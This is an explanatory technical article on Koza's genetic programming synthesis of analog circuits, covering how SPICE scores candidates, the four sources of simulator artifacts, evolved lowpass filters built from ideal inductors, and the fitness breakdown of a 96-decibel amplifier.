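# Circuit-simulator artifacts in genetic programming synthesis of analog circuits

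## How genetic programming designs a circuit and SPICE scores it

Analog circuits, such as those in radios, audio amplifiers and sensors, handle continuously varying voltages and currents, whereas digital circuits use two levels that represent 0 and 1. Analog design was still largely manual work for specialists in the mid-1990s, when the computer scientist John Koza and his colleagues began to automate it with genetic programming, a search method that breeds a population of programs by selection, crossover and mutation. They scored each candidate circuit by simulating it in SPICE (Simulation Program with Integrated Circuit Emphasis) rather than building it. SPICE is the standard family of programs that numerically compute a circuit's voltages and currents from a description of its parts and connections.

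Some of the winning circuits matched designs that engineers already knew and trusted. Others scored well for reasons that would not hold in a physical circuit: coils with no resistance, supply currents that would destroy a transistor, a numerical quirk of the simulator, or behavior that the SPICE runs were not set up to test. In some cases the designers reported the fault themselves, and in others a later check exposed it. In the rest, a fault is only suspected, based on the published score and circuit diagram.

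Analog circuits are built mainly from four kinds of component. A resistor opposes current, and the voltage across it is proportional to the current through it. A capacitor stores charge, and current flows through it only while its voltage changes. An inductor, usually a coil of wire, stores energy in a magnetic field and opposes changes in current. A transistor lets a small current or voltage at one terminal control a larger current between two others, which makes amplification possible.

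A circuit's topology is which components it has and how they connect, and its sizing is the components' numerical values. For example, two resistors in a row across a battery form a topology, and 1,000 ohms and 2,000 ohms are a sizing for it. Koza, Bennett and colleagues (1997) set out to automate both at once. They applied one method to eight circuits, including a lowpass filter, an amplifier, a temperature sensor and a voltage reference, and got a satisfactory design for each on the first or second run. For each problem they supplied little more than the number of inputs and outputs, the available component types and a fitness measure. The fitness measure is a number computed from simulation results and used to select which circuits reproduce, and in Koza's work a lower number is better.

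### Growing a circuit from a program

Genetic programming represents a program as a tree, with each function above its arguments. A circuit is not a tree, because its wires form loops. Koza's group converted trees into circuits through a growth process, an idea they took from developmental biology and from earlier work by Kitano and Gruau on growing neural networks.

Each candidate circuit grows from an embryonic circuit, which contains a voltage source for the input signal, a resistor next to the source, a load resistor, a probe point where SPICE reads the output, and one or more modifiable wires. The fixed sources, loads and probe points make up the test fixture, which is the same for every candidate. Each program tree changes only the modifiable wires, step by step.

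Component-creating functions turn a wire or an existing component into a resistor, capacitor, inductor, diode or transistor. Connection-modifying functions change how the parts are connected. For example, SERIES puts a copy of a component and a new wire in series with the original, while PARALLEL0 puts the copy in parallel with it. Other functions add a connection to ground or a power supply, or link two distant points of the circuit. Each part that can still change has a "writing head", a pointer linking it to a place in the tree. The function END removes this pointer.

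Small arithmetic subtrees set the component values by adding and subtracting random constants between −1 and +1. Each result maps to a value on a logarithmic scale that spans ten orders of magnitude, in kilohms for resistors, microfarads for capacitors and microhenries for inductors.

In *The Design of Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming*, Koza, Bennett and colleagues give a small example tree. Its top node joins two branches, one for each modifiable wire of the embryo, and the functions run level by level. The left branch begins with C, which turns its wire into a capacitor. The right branch begins with FLIP, which reverses the polarity of its wire and so has no electrical effect. On the next level, SERIES expands the capacitor into three pieces (the original, a copy and a new wire), while a "no operation" function on the right delays that branch by a step. On the level below,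 another FLIP acts on one of the three pieces, a second SERIES divides another, and L turns the remaining piece into an inductor. On the right, L turns the other modifiable wire into an inductor as well.

The inductor on the left gets its value from the subtree −0.640 − 0.749, which equals −1.389. Taken as a power of ten, this gives about 0.04 microhenries. But the component still has its writing head, and another L is directly below in the tree, with the constant −0.123. This function turns the component into an inductor again, and its value of about 0.75 microhenries replaces the earlier one. Growth ends when every path has reached its END.

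The system then writes the finished circuit as a netlist, the text list of components, values and connections that SPICE reads. A line such as "L1 2 3 0.53u" describes a 0.53-microhenry inductor named L1 between points 2 and 3. SPICE has 217,000 lines of code, and Koza's group had to modify it considerably so that it could run inside the genetic programming system. SPICE cannot simulate most of the random circuits in a first generation, so the system gives them a very bad score.

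For the others, the score usually has the form

F = Σ wᵢ |Vᵢ − Tᵢ|

where Vᵢ is the simulated voltage at the probe point in test case i, Tᵢ is the target voltage, and wᵢ is a weight that rises steeply once the error exceeds what the designers regard as acceptable. A filter that must pass signals below 1 kHz has a test case for each of 101 frequencies. For some problems the group used another quantity: they scored a circuit that steers a mobile robot by the robot's total travel time to 72 target points.

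Circuits with low scores are the most likely to become parents. Crossover swaps subtrees between two parent programs. A subtree for a component value can replace only another such subtree, so the offspring always describes a circuit. Mutation makes a random change to one program. The system then grows a circuit from each new program, simulates it and scores it.

Koza and colleagues worked at a large scale for the time, with 640,000 circuits in each generation, 10,000 on each of 64 processors arranged in a grid. After every generation, each processor sent copies of 2% of its circuits to each of its four neighbors, with better circuits more likely to be chosen, so successful designs could spread through the whole population. A finished design took about 38.6 million circuit evaluations at about 0.25 seconds each, or some 112 days of computing on one processor and 42 hours on 64. The hardest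 problems took longer. One amplifier appeared in generation 109, after some 70 million candidates.

### What each SPICE analysis computes

SPICE can analyze a circuit in several ways, and the experimenters choose which to base the score on. *Ngspice User's Manual* (Vogt, Atkinson and colleagues, 2026) documents the current open-source descendant of Berkeley's SPICE3. Koza's simulator belonged to the same family, and the four basic analyses have kept their definitions.

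The operating point is the set of steady voltages and currents in a circuit with constant inputs. To find it, SPICE holds every source constant and solves for a state in which no voltage or current changes. The current through a capacitor is C·dv/dt and the voltage across an inductor is L·di/dt. With both derivatives at zero, as Kundert explains in *The Designer's Guide to SPICE and Spectre*, a capacitor acts as a gap in the circuit and an inductor as a plain wire. The calculation does not show how long the circuit takes to settle, or whether it settles at all. The solution may be an unstable equilibrium, like a pencil balanced on its point. Cooman, writing about the stability of microwave circuits, calls an unstable solution "physically immaterial" and considers a separate stability test mandatory before building the circuit.

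A DC sweep repeats the operating-point calculation at a series of constant input voltages to trace a curve of output against input. With two inputs, one sweep runs inside the other. For the robot controller, Koza and colleagues stepped both inputs from −4 to +4 volts in steps of 0.2, giving 1,681 operating points. These points map the circuit's static behavior thoroughly, including curvature and saturation that a single point would miss. But each point is a steady state, so a circuit that takes a second to reach the correct output produces the same curve as one that takes a microsecond.

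AC small-signal analysis computes a circuit's gain and phase at each frequency. SPICE first finds the operating point, then replaces each transistor or diode with a linear approximation around that point and solves the resulting linear circuit at one frequency after another. The approximation works because a smooth curve looks linear "if you look at small enough changes", as *Incremental (Small Signal) Analysis* puts it. The analysis ignores limits on the size of the signal. In a linear circuit, doubling the input always doubles the output, so an amplifier on a 15-volt supply can show an output of 1,000 volts. A real amplifier would clip, flattening the peaks of the signal at the supply voltage. O'Reilly's *Chapter 4. AC Analysis* makes this point and recommends transient analysis for such effects. AC analysis also doesn't show whether a circuit is unstable. According to *Complex representation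 of sinusoidal signals*, the small-signal response of an unstable circuit can be computed but never observed, because the disturbance from switching on never dies away.

These limits matter less for a filter made only of ideal capacitors and inductors. Such a filter is already linear, so the approximation introduces no error, and any problems must come from the parts.

Transient analysis computes voltages and currents over time, in small steps, and comes closest to what an oscilloscope would show. It shows clipping, delay and distortion, but only for the input waveform and time interval that the user specifies. It also normally starts from an operating point that SPICE has already computed with the power supplies at full voltage, so it doesn't simulate the circuit being switched on. If that operating point is an unstable equilibrium, the circuit may stay there in a simulation without noise.

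An amplifier with a target gain of 60 decibels (an output 1,000 times the input) shows how the analyses complement one another. Koza and colleagues evolved it using only DC sweeps, scoring each candidate on its outputs at five constant input voltages. They then examined the best circuit with three analyses. The DC sweep gave a gain of 60 dB and an unwanted constant offset of 0.2 volts at the output. A transient analysis with a 1,000 Hz signal gave 59.7 dB, an offset of 0.18 volts and distortion of 0.17%. The AC analysis gave 59.7 dB at 1,000 Hz and showed that the gain held up to about 79,000 Hz. This agreement is evidence in the circuit's favor because the score had never measured the circuit's response to a changing signal, although it had penalized curvature in the static response, which is one cause of distortion. The evidence is limited because all three analyses use the same transistor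 models and the same perfect power supply.

### Simulator artifacts and their four sources

A simulator artifact is good simulated performance that depends on a feature of the model, solver or test setup and would not appear in a built circuit. A strange-looking topology is not an artifact if it works when built, and neither is a circuit that also fails in simulation. Artifacts have four sources that need different checks.

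Component values are the simplest source of artifacts. SPICE accepts any value in the netlist, and a range of ten orders of magnitude can run from 0.01 ohms to 100 million ohms. An inductor in a netlist also has no winding resistance unless somebody adds it, so a filter may meet its specification only with large coils that have no resistance. A designer can check for these artifacts by simulating the circuit again with values that manufacturers sell, including the components' losses and tolerances.

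A device model is the set of equations and parameters by which SPICE represents a component such as a transistor. Oxford University Press' *SPICE Device Models and Simulation Examples* says that a simulation's value to a designer depends entirely on the quality of these models. Koza's group used models of two common transistors, the 2N3904 and the 2N3906. The equations describe how such a transistor conducts but don't include a current at which it burns out. Vogt and colleagues give a default temperature of 27 °C for the whole circuit, and the temperature stays fixed throughout the simulation, however much power a part dissipates. A small simulated transistor can therefore carry several amperes and remain at room temperature. To address this, a designer can compare each current with the manufacturer's limits or switch to a more detailed model.

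The numerical solver is a source because SPICE approximates its answers. It guesses the voltages, improves the guess by the Newton–Raphson method, and stops when two successive guesses are close enough. For a voltage v, the condition is

|vₖ₊₁ − vₖ| ≤ 0.001 · max(|vₖ₊₁|, |vₖ|) + 1 microvolt

with a similar rule for currents. The condition compares one guess with the next, and the distance to the true solution does not enter into it. If the method fails from its starting guess, SPICE can fall back on what *Achieving Accurate Results with a Circuit Simulator* describes as continuation methods, which begin with an altered circuit that is easier to solve. Circuits with strong positive feedback cause particular trouble, since they may have several solutions or an unstable one. Example: a circuit gets a high score at a balance point that real hardware would leave within microseconds. Tighter tolerances,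 a different starting guess or a different simulator will often bring such a case to light.

The remaining source is behavior that the fitness measure leaves out, and everything SPICE computed may still be correct. For example, an amplifier that scores very well at five constant voltages can oscillate as soon as it is switched on. Supply current can also be left out. SPICE computes it in every run, but it doesn't affect a score based only on output voltage. The check is to run the missing analysis or read the missing quantity from SPICE's results.

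An artifact in one circuit can have several sources. An amplifier with an impossible supply current can evolve only if the transistor model never burns out and the score ignores current, so either a better model or a broader score would have prevented it. Distinguishing the sources helps most in judging which artifacts a given check can detect. Koza and colleagues, for instance, simulated all their evolved circuits again in MicroSim, a commercial simulator. This is a reasonable test for solver errors, although MicroSim also descends from Berkeley SPICE, but it can't detect artifacts caused by ideal inductors because MicroSim treats them as ideal too.

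### Why selection finds these weaknesses

Human designers use SPICE with the same models and tolerances, but they run into artifacts far less often, partly because they start from knowledge of real hardware. Aaserud and Nielsen, whom Koza and colleagues quote on the state of the field, wrote that analog design takes "a thorough knowledge of the process characteristics", meaning how a particular chip factory's parts behave. An engineer begins with topologies that have worked in hardware and picks values from a catalog. Most of the circuits that SPICE simulates inaccurately are ones such an engineer would never try.

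Koza's group deliberately gave the search no Kirchhoff's laws and none of the mathematics of filters. They rightly counted it as a strength that the search produced good circuits anyway, since it rediscovered textbook filter designs from the score alone. But the search also lacks the habits that keep a human designer away from absurd currents and parts that nobody can buy. A requirement that every engineer takes for granted has no effect on the search until someone writes it into the fitness measure, the list of components or the range of values.

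If each candidate's score is its true quality plus a simulation error, and the errors are independent and normally distributed, then the largest error in a candidate's favor averages about 1.5 standard deviations among ten candidates and about 5.5 among 38.6 million. The best score in a very large population is therefore more likely to be partly due to error than the best of a handful that an engineer tries in an afternoon.

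This toy calculation probably understates the problem, because candidates in genetic programming are not independent. A circuit that gains a little from a flaw in the model has more offspring, which inherit the benefit, and crossover and mutation produce some that gain more. An exploit too complicated to appear in one random draw can therefore build up over sixty generations. An engineer who came across the same flaw would probably find the result suspicious and investigate, but genetic programming immediately favors circuits that score better because of it.

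Genetic programming produces circuits that work when the simulation is accurate over the whole range the search can reach and the score covers what the user cares about. The obvious remedy for artifacts is to add analyses and limits to the score, but in the 1990s the obstacle was computing time. A second analysis as long as the first, run on every candidate, would have lengthened a 42-hour run to 84 hours.

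## Lowpass filters evolved from ideal inductors and capacitors

Koza's group introduced its method with the lowpass filter, which is also the clearest case for judging how ideal parts affect a design. The candidate circuits contain only capacitors and inductors between two fixed resistors, so if one works in SPICE but fails when built, the parts are almost certainly the cause.

### The task and its score

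The filter in the 1997 task had to pass frequencies below 1,000 Hz (the passband) and suppress frequencies above 2,000 Hz (the stopband). A 2-volt source drove it through a 1,000-ohm resistor, and the output was measured across a 1,000-ohm load. The two equal resistances halve the voltage, so a filter that has no effect at low frequencies delivers 1 volt to the load. Koza's group set 1 volt as the passband target and accepted anything down to 970 millivolts. In the stopband the target was zero and the limit was 1 millivolt, which is 60 decibels below the passband target.

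*Method and apparatus for automated design of complex structures using genetic programming*, a patent that describes these runs, gives the full scoring rule. SPICE computes the output at 101 frequencies from 1 Hz to 100,000 Hz, with 20 in each tenfold range. Of these, 61 lie in the passband, 35 in the stopband and 5 in the gap between them, where any output is acceptable. The score is the sum of the deviations from the target, in volts, with a weight of 1 for deviations within the limit and 10 for those outside it. A circuit with no output therefore scores 61 × 1 × 10 = 610. The median circuit in the first random generation had this score because its output received no power from the source.

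This version of the score does not depend on the number, price or size of the parts. Losses affect it only if the simulated parts have them, and these parts had none.

### Ladders, a bridged T and an elliptic filter

The best of the 320,000 random circuits in the first generation scored 58.71 and met the limits at 51 of the 101 frequencies. The best circuit met them at 86 frequencies by generation 13 and at 99 by generation 23. In generation 32, a circuit met all 101, with a score of 0.00781. Every deviation in a fully compliant circuit has a weight of 1, so this circuit's deviations total 7.81 millivolts across the range. No passband voltage can therefore be off by more than 7.81 millivolts, while the specification allows 30, and this unused margin matters once the coils have resistance.

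The circuit is a ladder with seven rungs. Inductors run in series from source to load, and a capacitor connects each junction to ground. The inductors impede high frequencies, and the capacitors divert whatever high-frequency signal remains to ground. Standard Butterworth and Chebyshev filters have the same topology, though the evolved component values match neither exactly.

Another run produced a ladder with 19 rungs in generation 76. It has 17 inductors of 0.203 henries and 17 capacitors of 201 nanofarads, plus four parts with other values at the two ends. A long ladder of identical rungs, each with inductance L and capacitance C, behaves at low frequencies like a cable with a characteristic resistance of √(L/C), and it stops transmitting above a cutoff frequency of 1/(π√(LC)). Here the resistance is 1,005 ohms, almost equal to the source and load resistances, and the cutoff is 1,576 Hz,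 inside the gap between the two bands. George Campbell patented this kind of ladder for telephone lines in 1917, and the search arrived at the same proportions without a formula for the resistance or the cutoff.

The ladder is also far longer than the task requires. By the standard formula for such ladders, each rung reduces a 2,000 Hz signal by about 12.5 decibels, so five rungs would reach the required 60. The ladder's seventeen rungs give about 212 decibels, which would leave about 25 trillionths of a volt at the output. SPICE computes this voltage correctly for the ideal circuit, but it would be unmeasurable in a real one because the load resistor's thermal noise is tens of thousands of times larger.

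Other runs found different topologies. One ended in generation 64 with a "bridged T", in which an extra component bypasses the T formed by three others. Some runs used automatically defined functions, subprograms that the main program can call several times to add copies of the same parts. These runs produced an elliptic filter in generation 31, with a score of 0.0850. Each of its five branches to ground contains an inductor as well as a capacitor. At one frequency their impedances cancel and the branch becomes a short circuit, which creates a deep notch in the response. Wilhelm Cauer invented this design, which achieves the steep drop between the bands with fewer parts than a plain ladder.

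Four generations later, the same run reached a score of 0.00752 with a more complicated circuit, in which a subprogram called four times builds a triangle of two inductors and a capacitor. The published values for this circuit include inductors of 56,000 microhenries and capacitors of 128 and 0.112 nanofarads. The lowest lowpass score in the patent, 0.000765, came from a run in which the search could also add and remove subprograms. The resulting circuit has at least 22 inductors. One subprogram, called six times, adds three inductors in series each time. Another, called three times, adds an inductor of 28,600 microhenries each time, and a third adds a single inductor of 37,300 microhenries.

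This score did not penalize ideal inductors, so nothing favored circuits with fewer of them. In one run, Koza's group added a penalty by scoring any circuit that met all 101 limits only on its number of parts, with an inductor counting twice as much as a capacitor. The first compliant circuit had ten inductors and four capacitors. Fifteen generations later, the search had removed two inductors from a series of four and adjusted three other values to compensate. The resulting filter has 12 components and still meets every limit.

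### How a constant becomes a component value

Each component has a value of 10ˣ units, where x is the result of its arithmetic subtree. In the first-generation circuit that the previous section followed, the capacitor's subtree works out as follows:

0.963 − ((−0.875 − (−0.113)) − 0.880) = 2.605

The constant 2.605 gives a capacitor of 403 nanofarads, the value in the patent, because 10^2.605 is 403. The unit must be nanofarads, although the later chapter by Koza and colleagues specifies microfarads. In the same circuit, the constant −0.657 gives an inductor of 0.220 microhenries.

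On a logarithmic scale, adding to x multiplies the component value. Adding 0.1 increases the value by 26%, whether it started at 1 microhenry or at 10,000. This lets a search cover ten orders of magnitude without spending nearly all its trials on the largest values. Larger values need more constants, because no constant exceeds 1. A 56,000-microhenry inductor needs x = 4.748, which takes at least five constants.

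The scale is not weighted toward values that manufacturers sell. Manufacturers make components in a series of preferred values, for instance 24 per tenfold range, each about 10% above the last. That series includes 56 millihenries but not 55.5, a distinction the search does not make. Both inductances appear in the run that produced the elliptic filter, 55.5 millihenries in generation 16 and 56 in generation 35.

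Components with very small values are often unnecessary but harmless. At 1,000 Hz the 0.220-microhenry inductor has a reactance (its opposition to alternating current, 2πfL) of 0.0014 ohms. Between 1,000-ohm resistors it acts like a piece of wire, so an engineer could delete it. Large inductors are more of a problem, because a coil of several hundred millihenries needs many turns of wire, which add resistance.

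### What ideal parts leave out

Real inductors and capacitors differ from the ideal ones in a netlist in at least five ways. The lowpass task is simple enough to estimate how much each difference would matter, and the estimates below are illustrative calculations from the published task and component values. Koza's group reported no faults caused by these differences in the filters, and its repeat simulation in MicroSim could not have revealed any.

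Winding resistance is the most serious. At the lowest frequencies the circuit reduces to the source resistor, the total winding resistance R and the load in series. The output is

V = 2 × 1,000 / (2,000 + R)

and it stays above 970 millivolts only if R is below about 62 ohms. For a ladder with seven inductors, that allows roughly 9 ohms each. Take an inductor of 318 millihenries, the value that standard tables give for the central coil of a Butterworth ladder with a 1,000 Hz corner and 1,000-ohm resistors. Its reactance at 1,000 Hz is about 2,000 ohms. The ratio of reactance to resistance, called the quality factor or Q, would have to be about 226. That is a demanding figure for a large coil at an audio frequency.

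The 19-rung ladder fares worse. Split among its 17 identical coils, the 62 ohms allows 3.6 ohms each, so each 0.203-henry coil needs a Q of at least 350. If the coils had a Q of 50, each would have about 25 ohms, for a total of about 434, and the low-frequency output would drop to 0.82 volts. Every passband point would then miss its limit, and the score would rise above 100, worse than that of the best random circuit in the first generation.

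A little amplification after the filter could correct the drop to 0.82 volts if it were even across the passband, but the loss grows with the time a signal takes to pass through the ladder, and signals near the cutoff take longest. At 1,000 Hz the loss in decibels is about 1.3 times the loss at low frequencies. After amplification, the output at 1,000 Hz would still be about 6% low, twice what the specification allows. The 62-ohm figure is therefore too high, and the real limit for a ladder with this cutoff is nearer 48 ohms.

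A coil self-resonates because of the small capacitance between its turns. Above a certain frequency, this capacitance carries more current than the inductance does, and the part stops behaving as an inductor. With an assumed stray capacitance of 100 picofarads, the 0.203-henry coil resonates at about 35,000 Hz, well inside the tested range. This has little effect on a ladder. At 100,000 Hz the stray capacitance has a reactance of about 16,000 ohms, while the 201-nanofarad capacitor beside it has a reactance of about 8 ohms, so nearly all the signal still goes to ground. The circuit with the 0.112-nanofarad (112-picofarad) capacitor is more doubtful, because that capacitor is about the size of the assumed stray capacitance and a builder would have difficulty controlling the value that the search produced.

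Leakage through the capacitors hardly matters here. The combined resistance of all the leakage paths would have to fall to about 16,000 ohms before the output dropped below 970 millivolts, and a decent film capacitor has a leakage resistance of many millions of ohms.

Nonstandard values are also a minor problem for the ladder. Replacing 0.203 henries with 0.200 and 201 nanofarads with 200 moves the cutoff from 1,576 to 1,592 Hz. If only 220-millihenry coils and 220-nanofarad capacitors were available, the cutoff would be 1,447 Hz, still between the two bands. The repeated values help too, because a builder can order 17 copies of one part. Values repeat because SERIES and the subprograms copy a component together with its value as the circuit grows.

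### Why errors in value do less harm than resistance

Tolerance is the difference between a part's labeled value and its actual one, commonly 5% or 10%. A filter that the search tuned to within a few millivolts still works in the passband even when every part is slightly off, for a reason that filter designers have known since the 1960s.

A 2-volt source with 1,000 ohms in series can deliver at most 1 milliwatt to a load, which is 1 volt across a 1,000-ohm load. Ideal inductors and capacitors neither create nor consume power, so no choice of component values can raise the output above 1 volt. When a filter delivers 1 volt, its output is at its maximum, so a small error in a component's value in either direction causes a loss that grows only with the square of the error. If every inductor in the long ladder were 10% too large and every capacitor 10% too small, the characteristic resistance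 would rise to about 1,110 ohms and the output well below the cutoff would fall by at most 6 millivolts. The effect is larger close to 1,000 Hz, where the ladder is less well matched to its resistors.

The argument applies to any network of ideal inductors and capacitors between these two resistors, including the bridged T and the elliptic filter. It does not cover resistance within the network, because a resistor always consumes power and the damage is proportional to the resistance, even when the resistance is small.

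In the stopband, imperfect parts affect the topologies differently. If all the parts in the ladder are 10% too small, its cutoff rises to 1,751 Hz and each rung attenuates a 2,000 Hz signal by about 9 decibels instead of 12.5, but seven such rungs would still give 64 decibels. The elliptic filter depends on its notches, which are exact cancellations at particular frequencies. For example, a branch with 28.6 millihenries and 200 nanofarads has its notch at 2,100 Hz. If the coil has a Q of 50, the branch has a resistance of 7.6 ohms at the notch instead of zero, and on its own it would let through 15 millivolts, 15 times the limit. The other branches would reduce this, but the elliptic design is attractive because it saves parts by relying on those notches. A bridged T that uses its bypass to cancel the signal has the same weakness.

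The plain ladder is the evolved topology most likely to keep its response with ordinary parts, provided it isn't too long and the user can accept a lower output level. Whether the elliptic and bridged-T filters keep their response would depend on the quality of the coils.

A textbook ladder with the same number of coils has the same 62-ohm limit on their total resistance, and some textbook filters would do worse. According to Koza and colleagues, the specification calls for a fifth-order elliptic filter with a reflection coefficient of 24.3%, meaning that at its worst passband frequencies the filter reflects 24.3% of the incoming signal's amplitude. The output there is √(1 − 0.243²) = 0.970 volts, which is already the lower limit, so any coil resistance would push the output below it. The evolved seven-rung ladder is never more than 7.81 millivolts off in the passband, which leaves it at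 least 22 millivolts to spare. Engineers expect coils to have losses, so they would choose a filter with less ripple than the specification allows.

The ideal inductor is a fault in the specification of the parts, so it is not evidence against the topologies that genetic programming found. It would also affect a human design simulated in the same way. The search is more exposed to it only because the score did not penalize the use of 17 or 22 coils where a person would have stopped at a handful.

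In the run that penalized parts, having fewer coils left a larger share of the 62 ohms for each. But once a circuit met all 101 limits, its remaining deviations no longer affected the score, so a filter at 970.1 millivolts ranked equal to one at 999 millivolts with the same parts. Selection for fewer parts can therefore use up the margin that real coils need, and the 12-component filter may well have less margin than the ladders with more parts.

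### Remedies and their results

Later work changed either the parts available to the search or the conditions in which it scored a circuit.

The most direct change is to have the search choose component values from a manufacturer's list of preferred values instead of a continuous scale. Horrocks did this with a genetic algorithm that also chose the circuit's structure. The test case was an all-pass filter, a ladder of inductors and capacitors that changes a signal's timing but not its strength. Designers usually work with exact values and round them afterwards. Choosing the structure and values together lets the search find a structure that suits the available parts. This makes the search space much larger, but the algorithm searched it successfully. Preferred values solve the purchasing problem, which the estimates above suggest was the smaller one for a lowpass ladder. Later work on the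 same type of filter also modelled each preferred part's parasitic effects and included the circuit's sensitivity to component variation in the score.

*Practical passive filter synthesis using genetic programming* is closer to the 1997 method, since it evolves topology and values together. It deals with high-frequency filters, where a component's effective value changes with frequency and designers must choose from a discrete set. The evolved circuits met their specifications under those conditions and were economical. This is better evidence for evolved filters than a good score with ideal parts, because the model used during the search included nonideal behavior. The evidence still comes from simulation, and the accuracy of a frequency-dependent model is limited by the measurements used to build it.

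*Automated passive filter synthesis using a novel tree representation and genetic programming* describes a method that searches for small circuits without fixing the number of components. In many cases, its filters had fewer parts than those from traditional design methods. Whether fewer parts help in hardware depends on what the simulation includes. If the model has winding resistance, removing a coil removes a real loss, so selecting for small circuits also favors accurate ones. With ideal parts, the smaller circuit can be the one with no margin left. He and Yin (2020), in *Evolutionary design model of passive filter circuit for practical application*, were still developing evolutionary methods for practical use more than twenty years after the first evolved ladders.

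A more general filter design can still call for impractical parts. *Automatic Synthesis of Parameterized Topologies by Means of Genetic Programming* reports an evolved lowpass filter with five inductors and four capacitors whose values are formulas. The inductance of L1, for example, is 113/F1, where F1 is the edge of the passband. In henries and hertz, this gives 113 millihenries at 1,000 Hz, a coil that one can buy or wind, but 11.3 henries at 10 Hz. Inverse proportion is the correct scaling law for ideal filters, so one evolved circuit covers a family of specifications. But the formula also gives values at which a coil would be enormous or have far too much resistance, so a user has to know where it stops being practical. In later work, Koza's group dealt with extreme values more simply by narrowing the permitted range of component values to three orders of magnitude.

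In the late 1990s, Jason Lohn and Silvano Colombano of NASA's Ames Research Center evolved lowpass filters using a different representation, a linear list of instructions that each place a component and move to the next position. These lists can't describe every topology that Koza's trees can, but they can describe many that engineers use, including ladders, and the search needs much less computing. Restricting the search to simpler structures may exclude some odd circuits, but it doesn't address coil resistance, which a plain ladder has as much as any other filter.

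In 2005, Jianjun Hu and Erik Goodman used genetic programming to search for filters with robust topologies. Conventional robust design keeps the topology fixed and adjusts component values until the circuit tolerates errors. Hu and Goodman argued that the topology itself limits how much tolerance such adjustment can achieve. They found that changing the topology could make an evolved filter more resistant to both variations in component values and component failures.

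Their argument is most convincing for component failures. If one series inductor in a plain ladder breaks, the path from source to load is open and the output is zero, whatever the values of the other parts. Only a different topology can help, such as two larger inductors in parallel, so that one still conducts when the other fails. The argument is weaker for small errors in component values, at least in the passband, where a well-matched ladder already tolerates them.

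Scoring against faults also requires many more simulations. Testing a 14-component filter with each part disconnected and then short-circuited takes 28 simulations in addition to the normal one. A filter that passes all 28 can still miss the 970-millivolt limit if the coils were simulated without resistance, because component failure and ordinary loss are separate conditions and the score has to include both.

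## The 96-decibel amplifier evolved without a current limit

The evolved lowpass filters drew all their power from the signal source, at most a milliwatt, so their parts could never overheat. An amplifier also has a power supply. In a SPICE netlist that supply is ideal and delivers whatever current the circuit draws. Koza's group did not include that current in the score when they evolved the 96-decibel amplifier.

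The amplifier has a gain of 96 decibels, so its output is about 65,000 times its input. The group published it three times in about six months. *Design of a 96 Decibel operational amplifier and other problems* (Koza, Andre and colleagues, 1996) presented it as competitive with human work. *Evolution Using Genetic Programming of a Low-Distortion 96 Decibel Operational Amplifier* (Koza, Bennett and colleagues, 1997) gave the exact ratio as 64,860 to 1. *Design of a high-gain operational amplifier and other circuits* (Koza, Andre and colleagues, 1997) used the same amplifier to show that genetic programming can evolve both the topology and the sizing of such a circuit.

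An operational amplifier, or op-amp, is a high-gain amplifier that engineers rarely use at its full gain. They feed part of the output back to the input, which lowers the gain and makes it more accurate. The amount of feedback in the evolved circuit matters for nearly every figure in its results.

### A fixture with a 120-decibel ceiling

The embryonic circuit has two fixed resistors arranged as in a standard inverting amplifier. A 100-ohm resistor connects the signal source to the input of the evolved circuit, and a 100-megohm resistor connects the output back to that input. If the evolved circuit had infinite gain, its output would move until the current through the feedback resistor canceled the current from the source. A signal of 1 microvolt drives 10 nanoamperes through 100 ohms, and it takes 1 volt to drive the same current through 100 megohms. The output can therefore be at most 1,000,000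 times the input, or 120 decibels.

With a finite gain A in the evolved circuit, and R for the ratio of the two resistors, the gain of the whole amplifier is

G = R·A / (A + 1 + R)

Here R is 1,000,000 and G is 64,860, so A is about 69,400, provided the evolved circuit's input draws little current. The feedback removes only about 6% of A. An engineer who wanted a gain of 1,000 from the same circuit would use a 100-kilohm feedback resistor, and the feedback would remove more than 98% of A. So the fixture was a severe test of the transistors' offset and distortion, because feedback corrected almost none of either.

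A 100-megohm resistor is awkward in hardware because leakage across a damp or dirty circuit board can carry as much current as the resistor itself. Here, that much leakage would halve the effective feedback resistance and lower the gain by only about half a decibel.

Genetic programming filled in the rest of the circuit, using SPICE models of two cheap general-purpose transistors, the npn 2N3904 and the pnp 2N3906, in which the currents flow in opposite directions. SPICE ran a DC sweep of five input voltages from −10 to +10 millivolts on each candidate, and the score depended only on the five outputs.

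The best circuit has 25 transistors. It resembles the group's 60-decibel amplifier in some respects and falls well short of it in others:

| | 60 dB amplifier | 96 dB amplifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | 1,000 | 64,860 |
| Output with no input | 0.2 V | 7.44 V |
| Same offset divided by gain | 0.20 mV | 0.11 mV |
| Distortion | 0.17% | 7.07% |
| Bandwidth | 79,333 Hz | 1,078 Hz |
| Gain × bandwidth | 79 MHz | 70 MHz |
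| Fitness (lower is better) | 0.178 | 938,427 |

The larger amplifier's narrow bandwidth is only a minor weakness, because amplifiers commonly trade bandwidth for gain, and the product of the two is nearly the same in both circuits. The offset, the distortion and the very large fitness value need more explanation.

### What the score of 938,427 consists of

For the 60-decibel amplifier, as Koza and colleagues describe it, the score was the sum of an amplification penalty, a bias penalty and two nonlinearity penalties. "Bias" here means offset, the output voltage when the input is zero. (Engineers also use the word for the steady currents that keep transistors in their working range, which is the sense that matters for the CMOS amplifiers of later work.) The 96-decibel score has the same form:

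F = (1,000,000 − G) + 0.1·|V₀| + N₁ + N₂

G is the gain found from the sweep, V₀ is the offset in volts, and N₁ and N₂ measure how far the response departs from a straight line.

The amplification penalty is 1,000,000 − 64,860 = 935,140. The offset penalty is 0.1 × 7.44, or about 0.74. Subtracting both from the total leaves about 3,286 for the two nonlinearity penalties together. If these penalties are differences in slope between parts of the sweep, they total about 5% of the gain.

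The gain shortfall therefore makes up 99.65% of the score and the offset less than one part in a million. Removing the offset would have improved the score by as much as raising the gain from 64,860 to 64,860.74, an increase of about 0.0001 decibels. The offset could determine which of two candidates scored better only if their gain and linearity were practically identical.

Selection for gain is a more likely reason the offset stayed as low as 7.44 volts than the offset penalty, which can hardly have had that effect. An amplifier whose output is stuck at one of its supply voltages does not respond to small changes in its input, so it has no gain. Selection for gain therefore pushes the output away from both supply voltages, but not toward zero.

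The weight of 0.1 is more sensible for a target of 1,000. The 60-decibel amplifier's score was 0.178, so its gain was within 0.178 of the target. If its offset had the same weight, the 0.2 volts added 0.02 to the score, about a ninth of the total, and a candidate with a smaller offset could have had a real advantage. In the 96-decibel run, the gain never came close to its ceiling, so the offset never had a meaningful effect on the score.

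Measuring the shortfall in decibels would have changed this, because the amplifier is 23.8 decibels below the ceiling and 0.74 would be about 3% of its score. On the original scale, one more decibel at a gain of 64,860 changes the score by about 7,900 points. The weight would therefore have to be about 7,900 instead of 0.1 for a volt of offset to affect the score as much as a decibel of gain.

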